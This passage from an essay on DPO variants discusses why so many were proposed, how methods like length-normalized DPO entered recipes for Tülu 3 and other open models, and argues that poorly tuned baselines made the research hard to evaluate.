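A charitable explanation for the many variants of DPO is that it had several real defects, and fixing one does not fix the others. When Gopalan and colleagues simulated their three-answer example with unbalanced comparisons, IPO and DPOP, which were designed to fix other defects, put the answers in the same wrong order as DPO.

Some variants also have different aims, so comparing them by win rate misses their purpose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) separates methods that change the goal of training from those that mainly change how to pursue it. MaxMin-RLHF, for instance, changes the goal by combining people's preferences in an explicitly egalitarian way. Other methods treat training as a game between answers, which makes sense when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The survey places ORPO and SimPO among the changes to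 implementation, for which comparing scores is the right test.

The papers also gave small groups a way into post-training research. Lambert writes that DPO "catalyzed an entire academic movement" and that the first successful DPO models "opened the floodgates" in autumn 2023. Some people who entered the field this way later worked on open models such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Delta learning, which changed Olmo 3's preference data, came out of the same line of work.

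Nobody could have predicted which changes would last. Hugging Face traces the most widely adopted one, length-normalized DPO, to an experiment in the appendix of the SimPO paper that added one part of SimPO to ordinary DPO to see how much it contributed. The developers of Tülu 3 then used length-normalized DPO without the rest of SimPO. The SFT term in Llama 3's loss came from a paper on repeatedly training a model on its own reasoning, and NVIDIA's mixture of losses for Nemotron 3 came from work on models that process images.

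This uncertainty is a good reason to try many ideas, but it does less to justify how authors tested them. A wide search is useful only if somebody can tell which ideas worked, and poorly tuned baselines made that difficult. With modest extra work, authors could have made their results more useful by tuning DPO as carefully as their own method and reporting what each component added. The SimPO paper did much of this, and the experiment in its appendix has influenced published recipes more than SimPO itself has.
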